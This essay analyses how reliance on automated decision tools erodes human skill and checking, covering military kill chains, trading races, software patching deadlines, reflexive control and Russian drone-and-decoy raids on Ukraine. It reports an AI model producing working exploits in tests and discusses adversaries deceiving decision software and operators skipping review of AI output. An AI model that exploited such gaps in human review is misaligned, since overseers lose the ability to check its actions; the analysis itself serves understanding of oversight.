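In the company's records, about 90% of pull requests were labelled AI-authored by April 2026, so developers were probably writing much less code by hand. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month. If practice maintains skill, developers were more at risk of losing the ability to write code unaided than the ability to criticise it. But people who have stopped writing code may also gradually become worse at spotting what is wrong with it.

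Researchers have to test people without the tool, before they start using it and again after they have used it for some time, to find out whether their skill has faded. Activity records cannot show this. Suppose a group of clinicians detects 80% of tumours unaided and 90% with a tool. If they detect 80% after the tool is switched off, they have lost the tool's help but none of their skill. If they detect 74%, the six-point drop from their original unaided rate may reflect lost skill. A comparison group that never had the tool would help rule out other explanations, such as harder cases in the second test.

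A better alarm might speed up the slow reactions that Griffiths and colleagues measured in their air traffic control simulation, but only practice restores faded skill.

People get less done while they practise working without a tool. An air-defence crew that spends one shift in ten identifying tracks by hand will handle fewer tracks on that shift. A commander who already expects the crew to handle as many tracks as the tool allows has a reason to cancel the practice, and the crew may not discover until the tool fails that it has lost the skill.

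### Replacing one tool with another

An organisation may be tied to a particular tool even when alternatives exist. In March 2026 the US defence department designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over limits the company wanted on the use of its model, Claude, for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Claude was already widely embedded in military systems, and President Trump gave the military six months to phase it out, according to Fortune's *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

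Estimates of how long a replacement would take were much longer than six months. Brandsit's *How much does AI replacement cost?* cites Joe Saunders, chief executive of RunSafe Security, as estimating that recertifying systems to use new AI models would take 12 to 18 months. Capacity's *replacing claude could take 18 months* (2026) attributes a similar upper estimate to users inside the department. Both figures were forecasts made within weeks of the decision.

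Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that installing another model would take minutes, but retraining the people who had learned to rely on Claude would take much longer. People familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026) that operators would also have to reconfigure the data they feed into the models, re-examine how they share data with intelligence agencies, and test whether the replacements worked as expected.

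Air Force Times reported that some military users delayed giving up Claude and others prepared to return to it once the dispute ended. One IT contractor said staff "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI", and complained that a rival model, xAI's Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

These accounts show that changing suppliers is difficult, but not that the users had forgotten how to work without AI. Users can sensibly resist a switch because the tool they already have is better. Much of the delay would come from certification, which would take time even if every user could do the job by hand. But users could lose skill during a long delay if an organisation keeps the old tool running because it has no staff to cover the gap.

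### When tools free time for judgement

Tools can also reduce the load on people. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that an AI system called AutoIND cut the time to draft regulatory documents by about 97%. The study argues that this lets experts concentrate on emphasis, completeness and correct terminology. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" military tools would similarly take over technical detail and leave people more time for questions such as whether an attack complies with the laws of war.

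Whether people gain time depends on how long they need to review the output and how far their target rises. Let *t* be the time to do one item by hand, *p* the time a person spends operating the tool for each item, and *r* the time to review the result. If the target rises by a factor *k*, people gain time only when:

*k* < *t* / (*p* + *r*)

Suppose a document takes 60 minutes to write by hand, or two minutes to draft with the tool and 20 minutes to review. The writer can then produce about 2.7 times as many documents in the same time. If the target doubles, two documents take 44 minutes, which leaves 16 minutes of the original hour for harder questions. If the target triples, three documents take 66 minutes, and the writer has to work longer or review less. If each document needs 40 minutes of review, the writer can produce only about 1.4 times as many, so even a doubled target leaves too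 little time. The total time saved therefore depends heavily on how long the review takes, even when the tool cuts drafting time by 97%.

Managers can keep the saved time available by raising targets more slowly than the tool speeds up the work. They can also reduce *r* by choosing tools whose output is quick to verify. For example, an air-defence operator can check a recommendation faster if the tool shows the IFF reply beside it than if the tool gives only a threat score and she has to find the evidence herself.

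A company can still become dependent on a tool that saves time. The study of regulatory writing also lists needing fewer writers to finish the AI's drafts as an advantage. A company that employs fewer writers for that reason may produce better documents but be unable to meet its deadlines if the tool fails. To avoid this, it would need to keep enough people in practice to write its most urgent documents without the tool, and pay for capacity it does not normally use.

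## How a faster adversary shortens the time for decisions

Nobody on the operator's side can extend a deadline that an opponent sets, whereas a manager can lower a target that leaves too little time for checking. John Boyd, who devised the OODA loop, argued that the side that completes its decision cycle sooner makes the other side's decisions obsolete, because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

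Suppose one force needs ten minutes to observe, orient, decide and act, and its opponent needs four. By the time the slower force acts on what it first observed, the opponent has acted twice, at four and eight minutes. If the slower force adds a six-minute check, its cycle takes 16 minutes and the opponent completes four. The check makes the decision more likely to suit the situation first observed, but the delay lets the opponent act twice more, so the decision is less likely to suit the situation when it is carried out.

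Boyd also expected speed to confuse the opponent. In a lecture chart reproduced in Slightly East of New (2017), he reasoned that a force with a faster rhythm seems unpredictable because its adversaries cannot form a mental picture that matches what it is doing. His aim, quoted in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, was to surround them with uncertainty, doubt, mistrust and fear. In *Information Dominance or Information Overload?*, a student paper at the US Naval War College, Campo (2010) describes the end result as a commander who falls further behind until he can no longer function effectively.

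A tool can help with out-of-date information by shortening the decision cycle. It helps less when people have misunderstood what the opponent is doing, because it may only let them act on the misunderstanding sooner.

### From a faster opponent to a skipped check

Information stays useful until the situation it describes changes. The time left for checking is therefore:

time for checking = useful life of the information − time for the other steps − time for the action to take effect

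Suppose a missile launcher fires and drives away 30 minutes later. A targeting cell needs 14 minutes to find it, identify it and approve a strike, and the cell's missile takes another five minutes to arrive. That leaves 11 minutes, enough for a six-minute check against a second source. The table shows what happens as the opponent learns to leave sooner and the cell buys a tool that cuts its 14 minutes of work to four.

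| Launcher stays for | How the cell works | Find, identify, approve | Missile flight | Left for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | By hand | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 15 minutes | By hand | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | None (the missile arrives 4 minutes late) |
| 15 minutes | With the tool | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 12 minutes | With the tool | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |

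If the launcher stays in place for 15 minutes, the cell has time to check only because it uses the tool. The cell can still hit a launcher that leaves after 12 minutes, but it doesn't have time for the full check.

The cell becomes dependent on the tool before it has to stop checking the tool's output. Once the launcher stays in place for less than 19 minutes, the cell cannot work fast enough by hand to strike it, however skilled its staff are. The opponent can therefore make the cell dependent by moving the launcher sooner, without changing the tool or the staff.

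Faster decisions by the opponent are only one cause of short deadlines. If radar first detects an aircraft 60 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the air-defence operator has 200 seconds before it arrives. If it detects a missile at the same distance, flying at 900 metres a second, she has about 67 seconds. Those times depend on the weapon's speed and the radar's range, and would be the same even if the opponent had taken a week to plan the attack.

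A force can also slow its own decisions by gathering more data in the hope of keeping up. Campo reports that by 2010 US drones flew more than 40 continuous patrols over Iraq and Afghanistan and sent back nearly 1,000 hours of video a day. He notes that people can generally hold about four visual items in short-term memory, and that once they concentrate on one scene they are slower to notice changes in another. He predicted that a less capable enemy might one day decide faster than the United States because it had less to look at, but accepted that the slow pace of the wars at the time had not tested this. The memory figure comes from laboratory studies, not from operations centres.

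### A two-player example

Both sides may give up checking even if both would prefer to keep it. Suppose two rivals each choose between human pace, at which people check the tool's output, and machine pace, at which nobody does. A side that is faster than its rival gains 4, and a side that is slower loses 5. A side at machine pace also pays 2 for the errors that nobody catches. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. One side's results are:

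| | Rival at human pace | Rival at machine pace |
|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 0 | −5 |
| Machine pace | 4 − 2 = 2 | −2 |

Each side does better at machine pace, whichever pace its rival chooses. Against a rival at human pace, machine pace gives 2 instead of 0, and against a rival at machine pace it gives −2 instead of −5. Both sides therefore choose machine pace and end at −2, although both would have had 0 at human pace. Neither is faster than the other, and both suffer from the errors. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

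The result depends on how much unchecked errors reduce a side's payoff. If they reduce it by 4.5, switching to machine pace against a rival at human pace gives 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from staying at human pace. Against a rival at machine pace, switching gives −4.5, which is better than the −5 from staying. Each side now does best by matching the other, so the outcome is stable whether both operate at human pace or both at machine pace.

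| Cost of unchecked automation | Best reply to human pace | Best reply to machine pace | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Machine pace | Machine pace | Both at machine pace |
| Between 4 and 5 | Human pace | Machine pace | Both at human pace or both at machine pace |
| Above 5 | Human pace | Human pace | Both at human pace |

In the middle range, what a side believes about its rival can matter as much as what the rival does. Let *p* be the probability that a side assigns to its rival choosing machine pace. At a cost of 4.5, the side can expect −0.5 − 4*p* from machine pace and −5*p* from human pace, so machine pace is better when *p* is above 0.5. More generally, machine pace is better when *p* is greater than the cost minus 4. This threshold is 20% at a cost of 4.2 and 90% at a cost of 4.9.

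One side's false belief that its rival has automated its decisions can come true. If that side automates in response, the rival's best reply is to automate as well. The first side will then see a rival acting at machine speed and may think it was right all along.

Unlike the rivals in the example, real rivals differ in strength, meet repeatedly and can choose a pace between human and machine, for instance by checking only the decisions where an error would do the most harm. They might also agree to keep to human pace if each could verify that the other was doing so. And if an unchecked tool makes fewer harmful errors than people with time to check, both sides are better off at machine pace and there is no dilemma.

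### Decision speed in US and Chinese doctrine

US military doctrine has long treated faster decisions as a goal. Campo quotes the joint operations manual in force at the time, which said that timely intelligence should let commanders "make decisions and execute those decisions more rapidly than the adversary." The aims of the Pentagon's 2023 data and AI strategy include fast, precise kill chains (the steps from finding a target to striking it).

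The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 presents military AI as a race in which speed wins. It instructs the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as people intend. The instruction mainly concerns how quickly the department develops and adopts AI. A force could adopt a tool quickly and still give its operators time to check it, but the same reasoning could also be used to justify skipping the check.

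*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that humans make the decisions and AI makes no lethal ones. Lyngaas adds that the law holds commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI. A commander can therefore comply by approving each strike, whether or not anyone has had time to test the recommendation. Witnesses raised this problem at a congressional hearing in September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

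China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. This broad statement about technology reveals little about how much checking Chinese commanders would skip in order to decide sooner.

Public doctrine can still influence a rival's estimate of *p*. A planner in Beijing who reads that the Pentagon regards military AI as a race has a reason to expect US forces to act at machine pace, and a planner in Washington may read Chinese statements in the same way. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the question was "how fast you choose to — or can afford not to — run with scissors." Whether a country can safely move more slowly depends on how fast its opponent will be, which it has to guess in peacetime.

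### Trading shares in microseconds

Financial markets offer the most precise measurements of competition over speed. A futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and a fund that tracks the same index should rise and fall together. When one moves first, a trader can briefly buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one for a nearly certain profit. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured how long these price gaps lasted. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while their profitability stayed constant, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond.

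Traders' investment in speed therefore changed who won each race and how fast they had to be to win, but it did not eliminate the profit from winning. This resembles the two-player example, in which both sides give something up to go faster and neither gains an advantage.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races between traders in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Ordinary market data record only successful orders, so they obtained nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015 that included failed attempts to trade or cancel an order, which show who lost each race. For an average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, they counted 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was five to ten millionths of a second.

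The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. The top six firms won 82% of the races. Other traders took 20% of the trades on offer during races but had made 58% of the offers that someone else took. In other words, a faster firm often accepted a slower trader's out-of-date price before the slower trader could withdraw it.

These findings support the claims that faster rivals shortened the useful life of a price and that those who reacted late lost money. They don't show how people behave as the time for checking runs out, because that time had already run out before the measurements began. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to react to a simple signal, twice the median gap in 2005. People's work had moved to an earlier stage, and Aquilina and colleagues suggest that skilled staff may be the most important thing firms pay for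 in order to compete.

Tiny differences in speed matter so much partly because exchanges' rules put orders in a queue and handle them one at a time, so a firm that is a microsecond ahead takes the whole trade. Budish and colleagues argue that exchanges should process orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second, which would make a microsecond's lead almost worthless. War has no such queue, so deciding a second before an opponent does not guarantee that a commander will win.

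In markets, automation has brought benefits as well as wasteful races. Aquilina and colleagues note that the change from human to electronic trading has made trading cheaper overall. They estimate that ending the races would cut one of the remaining costs, that of finding someone to trade with, by a further 17%.

### Patching software before an attack

Cyber defence is closer to the operator's situation, because people still make the decisions and have less and less time to make them. When a software company discloses a flaw and releases a patch, attackers can study both to work out how to break into unpatched systems. Defenders have to install the patch before attackers work this out.

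The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, that the time between disclosure of a vulnerability and attack had fallen to days. It forecast that AI would "almost certainly" reduce this time further and that defenders without effective AI of their own would find attackers harder to track. NCSC New Zealand also warns that AI leaves organisations less time to patch.

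The NCSC also thought it unlikely that anyone would automate an advanced attack from start to finish by 2027. That forecast came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In the company's tests, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system by itself and produced working attacks on the Firefox browser 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for its predecessor, according to Federal News Network's *Federal vulnerability management is stuck. A patch wave is coming anyway* (2026). These are only parts of an attack, but they make the forecast look less reliable than it did in 2025. In the same tests, the model found no new way into fully patched and properly configured systems, so installing patches still works.

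Recent figures for the time available vary widely:

- The Zero Day Clock, a tracker that volunteers maintain, put the mean time from disclosure to confirmed attack at under one day, as Federal News Network reported in June 2026.
- Software vendors told Kevin Jones, head of information security at the drug company Bayer, that attacks now begin six hours and 40 minutes after the release of a patch. He repeated the figure to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*.
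- The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

The first and last figures must cover different cases or count them differently. If 29% of attacks begin more than a week after disclosure, those cases alone bring the mean to at least two days (0.29 × 7). The mean could be lower only if the tracker counted attacks that began before disclosure as negative times, or covered a different set of flaws. All such figures also leave out flaws that nobody attacks. They are good evidence that some attackers are very fast, but they don't reliably indicate how long a typical organisation has.

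The deadline can leave too little time to test a patch. According to Jones, a company used to allow seven to ten days to install a patch on a few isolated systems, test it and then extend it to the systems that face the internet. Seven days is about 25 times as long as the vendors' figure of six hours and 40 minutes. If that figure is right, a company that completes its usual test will sometimes finish after the attack has begun.

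Whether to install a patch without testing it depends on how exposed the system is. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing a breakdown that costs $100,000, an expected loss of $1,000. On a system open to the internet, a week's delay for testing might carry a 5% chance of an attack that costs $1 million, an expected loss of $50,000, so installing the patch at once is better. On an internal system where the chance of the same attack is 0.05%, the expected loss from the delay is only $500, so testing first is better.

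In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) similarly told federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off the less dangerous ones. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw if it affects a publicly exposed system, attackers are known to use it, they can automate the attack, and it gives them total control. Agencies may leave some low-risk flaws until the next major upgrade (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). The short deadline therefore applies to a minority of flaws, and staff can spend longer on the rest.

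CISA justified the directive partly by forecasting that AI "may further narrow" the time defenders have. The deadline is therefore shorter partly because CISA expects attackers to become faster. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a legal commentary, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that agencies may be unable to verify some of the information they need to sort the flaws. But three days is still more than ten times the vendors' figure, so the agencies must also examine the most exposed systems for signs that an attacker got in before they were patched.

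India has set a stricter limit of 12 hours for addressing flaws that attackers are already exploiting in internet-facing systems. Andrey Lukashenkov of the security company Vulners told Infosecurity Magazine that such deadlines are hard for large organisations to meet because of time zones and approval chains, and could encourage rushed fixes.

Automation is the obvious way to meet deadlines like these. The NCSC advises organisations to switch on automatic updates, and automatic "hot patching" where it does not disrupt service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. CISA requires agencies to automate their reports on unfixed flaws. According to Federal News Network's commentary, much of the delay comes from the officials who must approve each patch but lack the data to do so confidently and fear for their careers if they are wrong.

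With automatic updates, no operator accepts or refuses each patch, so nobody can show automation bias towards a particular one. But the organisation depends more on the software and the companies that supply the patches. Automatic updating may well be right for an exposed system, and the official advice supports it. It is the clearest case in this section of an adversary's speed removing a human check.

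### War games

A war game can safely test what players do when machines act faster than people. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the US research institute RAND, describes a game about a crisis in East Asia in which the rival forces had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

The RAND researchers presented their work as exploratory, and a single game can show only that such an outcome is possible. The designers decide how fast the machines act and what they may do, so they partly determine the result. Players also know that nobody will die. A stronger test would be to run many games with the same crisis, change only the opponent's speed, and record how often players checked a recommendation before acting on it.

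### When speed matters less

Sceptics of speed argue that players often gain less from being faster and lose less from being slower than enthusiasts assume, or that unchecked automation does more harm than enthusiasts assume. In the two-player example, if being faster gained only 1, being slower lost only 1.5, and automation reduced a player's payoff by 2, each player would do better at human pace whatever the other chose.

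Boyd would probably have objected to a race for raw speed. According to INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010), he hated oversimplification, but his work is often reduced to the slogan that the shorter loop always wins. TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) interprets him as emphasizing tempo relative to the opponent and variety in rhythm, because an opponent can learn to predict a force that is always fast. A commander also needs several ways of interpreting events and the ability to pick the right one. Slowing down can be an advantage, and weaker sides in irregular wars have often done so on purpose. If a force automates to shorten its cycle but its tool interprets every situation in the same way, it may therefore lose part of what Boyd thought made a short cycle valuable.

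Some critics reject the loop altogether. They argue that forces observe, interpret and act all the time but decide only occasionally, so an opponent has no single cycle to get inside. If they are right, the earlier comparison between a ten-minute and a four-minute cycle exaggerates how neatly one side can make the other's decisions obsolete.

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues instead that AI makes people more important in war, because data and judgement become more valuable as predictions become easier to make. AI might predict whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, for example, but a decision to strike it also requires good data and a judgement about what matters, such as how many civilian deaths the strike could justify. The argument is strongest where goals conflict or circumstances are new. It is weaker for the air-defence operator with 67 seconds, because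 commanders have to make most of those judgements in advance, when they set the rules for engaging a track.

The War on the Rocks article *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* accepts that machine speed is incompatible with the present standard of human oversight, and concludes that militaries should redesign it. They would first have to agree which judgements must stay with people. The article notes that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand. Choosing targets across a whole war involves far more varied situations, so rules written in advance would cover them less well.

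Forces can also decide faster without handing the decision to software. Campo describes how radio and then radar overwhelmed US naval commanders with raw data in the first half of the twentieth century. The Navy responded by creating the combat information centre, a room where trained staff plotted the radar readings and gave the captain a single picture. Campo recommends that senior commanders today stop watching individual video feeds and leave more decisions to their subordinates. *Easy Decisions Made Hard* (Holliday, 2013), a student paper at the Canadian Forces College, argues for trained intuition, by which an experienced commander recognises a familiar type of situation and acts without a full analysis. Neither student tested his proposal against an automated tool. Intuition can also fail, because a commander may recognise the wrong pattern, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

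Many military decisions do not have to be fast, because another step takes longer. In the launcher example, cutting the cell's work from four minutes to two only shortens the whole strike from nine minutes to seven, because the missile still takes five minutes to arrive. Saving a few minutes on the decision makes no practical difference when a government must consult its allies or a ship needs a week to reach the area.

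Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reported that planning air missions now takes 72 hours. That leaves time for checking. If a plan contains 100 targets and each needs a six-minute check, ten people can check them all in an hour. Their work need not delay the plan if they do it while others arrange fuel and aircraft. If planners with three days still skip the checks, staffing and targets are a more likely explanation than the enemy's speed.

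## How an adversary can create overload on purpose

An adversary with slow weapons can still overload an operator by presenting many targets at once. If a drone approaching at 50 metres a second appears on radar 60 kilometres away, the air-defence operator has 20 minutes to deal with it. If 100 such drones appear together, she has 12 seconds for each.

Speed reduces the time available for each decision, while volume increases the number of decisions that must be made in the same period. Adding operators helps with volume but not with speed. Ten operators could divide the 100 drones among themselves and have two minutes for each drone, but they would have no more time than a single operator to respond to one fast missile.

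### Reflexive control

Soviet and Russian military writers have long discussed overload as a weapon, as part of a theory called reflexive control, which the mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre developed in the 1960s. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) defines reflexive control as giving an opponent specially prepared information so that he voluntarily makes the decision the sender wants.

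To do this, a commander has to work out how the opponent thinks. The Russian officer S. Leonenko wrote in 1995 that every commander has a "filter", a stable set of concepts, knowledge and experience he uses to separate useful information from useless and true from false. The chief task is to find and exploit the filter's weak link. Thomas adds that computers are now part of the filter alongside people, so the theory also applies to automated decision tools.

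In 1997 another officer, S. A. Komov, listed the methods available, including distraction, exhaustion, deception and overload. Overload could mean sending the enemy a large amount of conflicting information, or sending him too many messages while he is preparing for battle. Conflicting information is harder to filter. Software can discard irrelevant messages, but when two relevant reports contradict each other, a person or a program has to choose between them.

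Overload fits the theory awkwardly, because a confused opponent may act unpredictably. Thomas's clearest example of steering an opponent involved very little information. In October 1993, opponents of President Yeltsin were occupying the Russian parliament building. The security services let protesters capture a police communications post, then broadcast a fake conversation between two officers about storming the building. Within minutes, the leaders of the occupation came out and urged the crowd to seize a television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

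An adversary can use a flood of information to steer an opponent only if the adversary can predict how the opponent will respond to overload. An opponent who always uses the same software to sort information may be easier to predict, at least for someone who knows how the software sorts. This is an inference from the theory, and Thomas gives no example of it.

### Whether the theory guides practice

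Jelmar de Kievit, a Dutch marine officer, examined Russia's actions before and during the first month of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He compared them with Komov's eleven methods and a twelfth he added, the disruption of computers and sensors. He found nine of the twelve in use, but not overload, and judged that the methods mostly failed. Ukraine stationed its best units near the Donbas, as Russia wanted, but Russian troops did not take Kyiv even though they outnumbered the defenders around the city by twelve to one.

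The twelve categories are so broad that almost any wartime trick fits one of them. Armies used feints and false reports long before Lefebvre, so finding them in 2022 is weak evidence that Russian planners were following his theory. Saíz Lasheras (2025), in *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, cites several researchers who found no reflexive control in Crimea or Ukraine, though their works date from 2017 to 2019. By contrast, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research group, traces Russia's present efforts to influence its opponents' reasoning back to the theory.

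An army can flood its opponent without such a theory, so the dispute matters mainly for guessing Russian intentions. Flooding also happens outside the battlefield. Small Wars Journal's *The Kremlin’s Cognitive Assault on Europe* (2026) describes Russia spreading large volumes of disinformation from many sources to weaken European support for Ukraine.

### How a flood shifts the sorting to the tool

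Suppose a raid contains 30 strike drones, which carry explosives, and a varying number of decoys, which are cheaper drones that resemble them. The operator has time to examine 60 tracks and identifies each of those correctly. Her tool flags 90% of strike drones and 10% of decoys. She can pick tracks at random or examine only flagged ones.

| Decoys | Tracks the tool flags | Share of flags that are strike drones | Strike drones she finds by hand | Strike drones she finds with the tool |
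|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 100% | 30 | 27 |
| 300 | 57 | 47% | 5 | 27 |
| 1,500 | 177 | 15% | 1 | 9 |

Without decoys, the operator does better if she ignores the tool. When there are 300 decoys, she finds about five times as many strike drones with the tool as without it. By adding decoys, the attacker has made it sensible for her to rely on the tool, without changing the tool or her skill.

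But three strike drones that she would have examined herself before the flood get past her unexamined. They will tend to be the ones the tool handles badly, perhaps because they fly differently from the drones its designers expected.

In the largest flood, the tool is as accurate as before, but there are so many decoys that they make up most of the tracks it flags. Her superiors could set it to flag fewer tracks, but it would then miss more strike drones.

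Designers often have the software refer unusual cases to a person, but a flood weakens this safeguard too. If the tool refers 2% of tracks, a raid of 50 tracks gives the operator one to review, and a raid of 1,500 gives her 30. If she can't get to them, the outcome depends on the software's default for unreviewed tracks, which someone set before the raid, probably with ordinary traffic in mind.

### Drone and decoy raids on Ukraine

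Russia's air campaign against Ukraine is the best-documented recent case of deliberate overload. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, Russia launched more than 38,000 long-range attack drones and decoys between January and November 2025, 64% of all it had launched since February 2022. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI* records that Russia launched more than 500 on each of 15 nights in 2025.

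Decoys make these numbers affordable. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reports that a Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed-136 attack drone costs $50,000 to $70,000, so one Shahed costs as much as 17 to 35 decoys. Decoys make up 35% to 40% of large raids, and Russia plans to build about 50,000 of them in 2026, alongside 60,000 attack drones.

Outside analysts agree that Russia wants to wear the defence down. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* says the decoys are mainly meant to distract attention and exhaust air defences, although some carry small munitions. *Russia’s Massed Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that overlapping flight paths and staggered waves also spread the defenders thin and use up their interceptors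 faster.

Ukraine intercepted 98% of long-range drones in February 2025 but as few as 80% in October, according to Kyiv Dialogue. At the lower rate, 200 of every 1,000 drones get through instead of 20. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reported that the rate had recovered to 89% by April 2026. In May, Russia launched 7,717 drones and missiles, and Ukraine's interception rate improved again. The foundation did not think the high number of attacks meant that Russia was achieving its strategic aims.

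Information overload may have contributed to the fall in 2025, but these figures do not show that it did. A crew that identifies every drone correctly can still run out of ammunition. CSIS also notes that newer Russian drones fly higher and exploit gaps in radar coverage.

Decoys can also make a defence appear to stop a larger share of the dangerous drones than it does. In December 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security counted 886 hits from 5,131 launches, a rate of 17%. If 40% of those drones were decoys and none of the decoys scored a hit, 29% of the strike drones got through.

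It is much less clear how much of the sorting was done by software. On the night of 15 September 2026, Russia sent 200 drones and Ukraine stopped 187 of them, according to the Ukrainian Air Force summary in UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with 200 drones* (2026). The summary attributes this to aircraft, missile units, electronic warfare units, drone units and mobile fire groups. The mobile fire groups are crews who shoot drones down from vehicles, so people still did that part of the work. Ukraine also has Patriot batteries, but the summary does not mention which Patriot mode crews used or whether people or software decided what to engage first.

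Russia's use of large raids and decoys is well documented, but the idea that the raids made Ukrainian crews leave more of their judgement to software is still a hypothesis.

### One tool, the same error everywhere

Human operators err in different ways. One misreads a speed, another is tired, and a third trusts the wrong report. If they all follow the same tool, they will all make the same mistake when it is wrong.

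Suppose ten operators at different posts judge the same track. In one case they work independently, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. In the other, all ten follow one tool that has a 10% chance of being wrong.

| | Ten independent operators | Ten operators following one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number who are wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody is wrong | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that more than half are wrong | About 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 10 |
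| Chance that all ten are wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

The average number of errors is the same, but the shared tool makes perfect results far more common and total failure a billion times as likely. This matters most when the posts are supposed to back each other up. If a drone has to pass all ten, one correct operator may be enough to stop it, but ten operators who all follow the same tool's judgement provide no more protection than one.

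One in ten billion is a best case for operators working without the tool, because it assumes their errors are independent, and real operators share training, briefings and bad weather. When operators do use the tool, even weak checking helps a great deal if each does it independently. If each catches 30% of the tool's errors, the chance that all ten are wrong falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 350 (0.1 × 0.7¹⁰). Overload that leaves no time for checking removes this protection.

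An error in a shared tool is also more useful to an adversary than one operator's mistake, because the adversary can exploit it at every post until the supplier corrects it, rather than at one post until the operator notices. The supplier's correction then reaches every post, whereas retraining ten operators takes longer and may not work equally well for all of them.

### Deceiving a tool

An error rate of 10% is an average over the cases in a test, but an adversary can choose which cases to send. If the tool is nearly always right about common types of aircraft and nearly always wrong about one rare type, an adversary who discovers this will send the rare type. The tool's error rate in that attack could then be close to 100%, even though its designers measured the 10% honestly.

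Leonenko, writing in 1995, saw that computers could both help and hinder deception. They process data quickly and accurately, which helps a defender notice inconsistencies in a story. But he thought they lacked human intuition and might accept something a person would find odd. Present-day software can compare far more kinds of evidence, but which effect is larger still has to be determined for each tool.

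Militaries have certainly deceived sensors. Thomas reports that Yugoslav forces fooled NATO's sensors over Kosovo, and NATO fired at fake targets as a result. De Kievit describes Russian decoys in 2022 that drew fire from Ukrainian air defences, revealing the defences' positions to Russian aircraft. There is less evidence that militaries have deceived software that recommends decisions. CSIS's *Russia Conducts Largest Air Attack on Ukraine to Date* mentions, but does not confirm, reports that Russian missiles carried new radar decoys to defeat Patriot interceptors.

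People also fall for fakes, as the parliament's occupiers did in 1993, so a tool's weaknesses justify working by hand only if people do better on the same cases. In the experiment by Biros, Daly and Gunsch, high workload weakened the link between trust in a tool and use of it, so a busy operator might keep following a tool even if she suspects that an enemy is feeding it false information.

### When a filter is the best defence

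The strongest argument for tools is that nothing else can cope with overload. In the raid with 300 decoys, the operator found 27 strike drones with the tool and about five without it. If an adversary deceived the tool into flagging only half of the strike drones, she would still find 15. She would do better without the tool only if deception cut the share it flagged from 90% to below about 18%.

That advantage depends on whether the tool can distinguish strike drones from decoys. If it flags both equally often, she finds no more strike drones with it than by picking at random. A filter therefore works best when the fakes differ from real targets in ways that are expensive to hide. Frontliner claims that Ukrainian air defences cannot tell decoys from strike drones. If so, a filter could still remove birds and radar clutter from the screen, but crews could not use it to decide which drones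 to ignore.

Defenders can sometimes avoid having to tell real drones from decoys by using interceptors cheap enough to fire at every drone. Suppose a strike drone that gets through does $500,000 of damage on average, and an interceptor costs $5,000 and always hits. Firing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the target is real exceeds 1%, and in a raid with 40% decoys that chance is 60%. A $4 million missile would not be worth firing on these figures, even at a drone that is certainly real. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung considers interceptor drones and the tracking of Russian flight routes crucial to Ukraine's defence.

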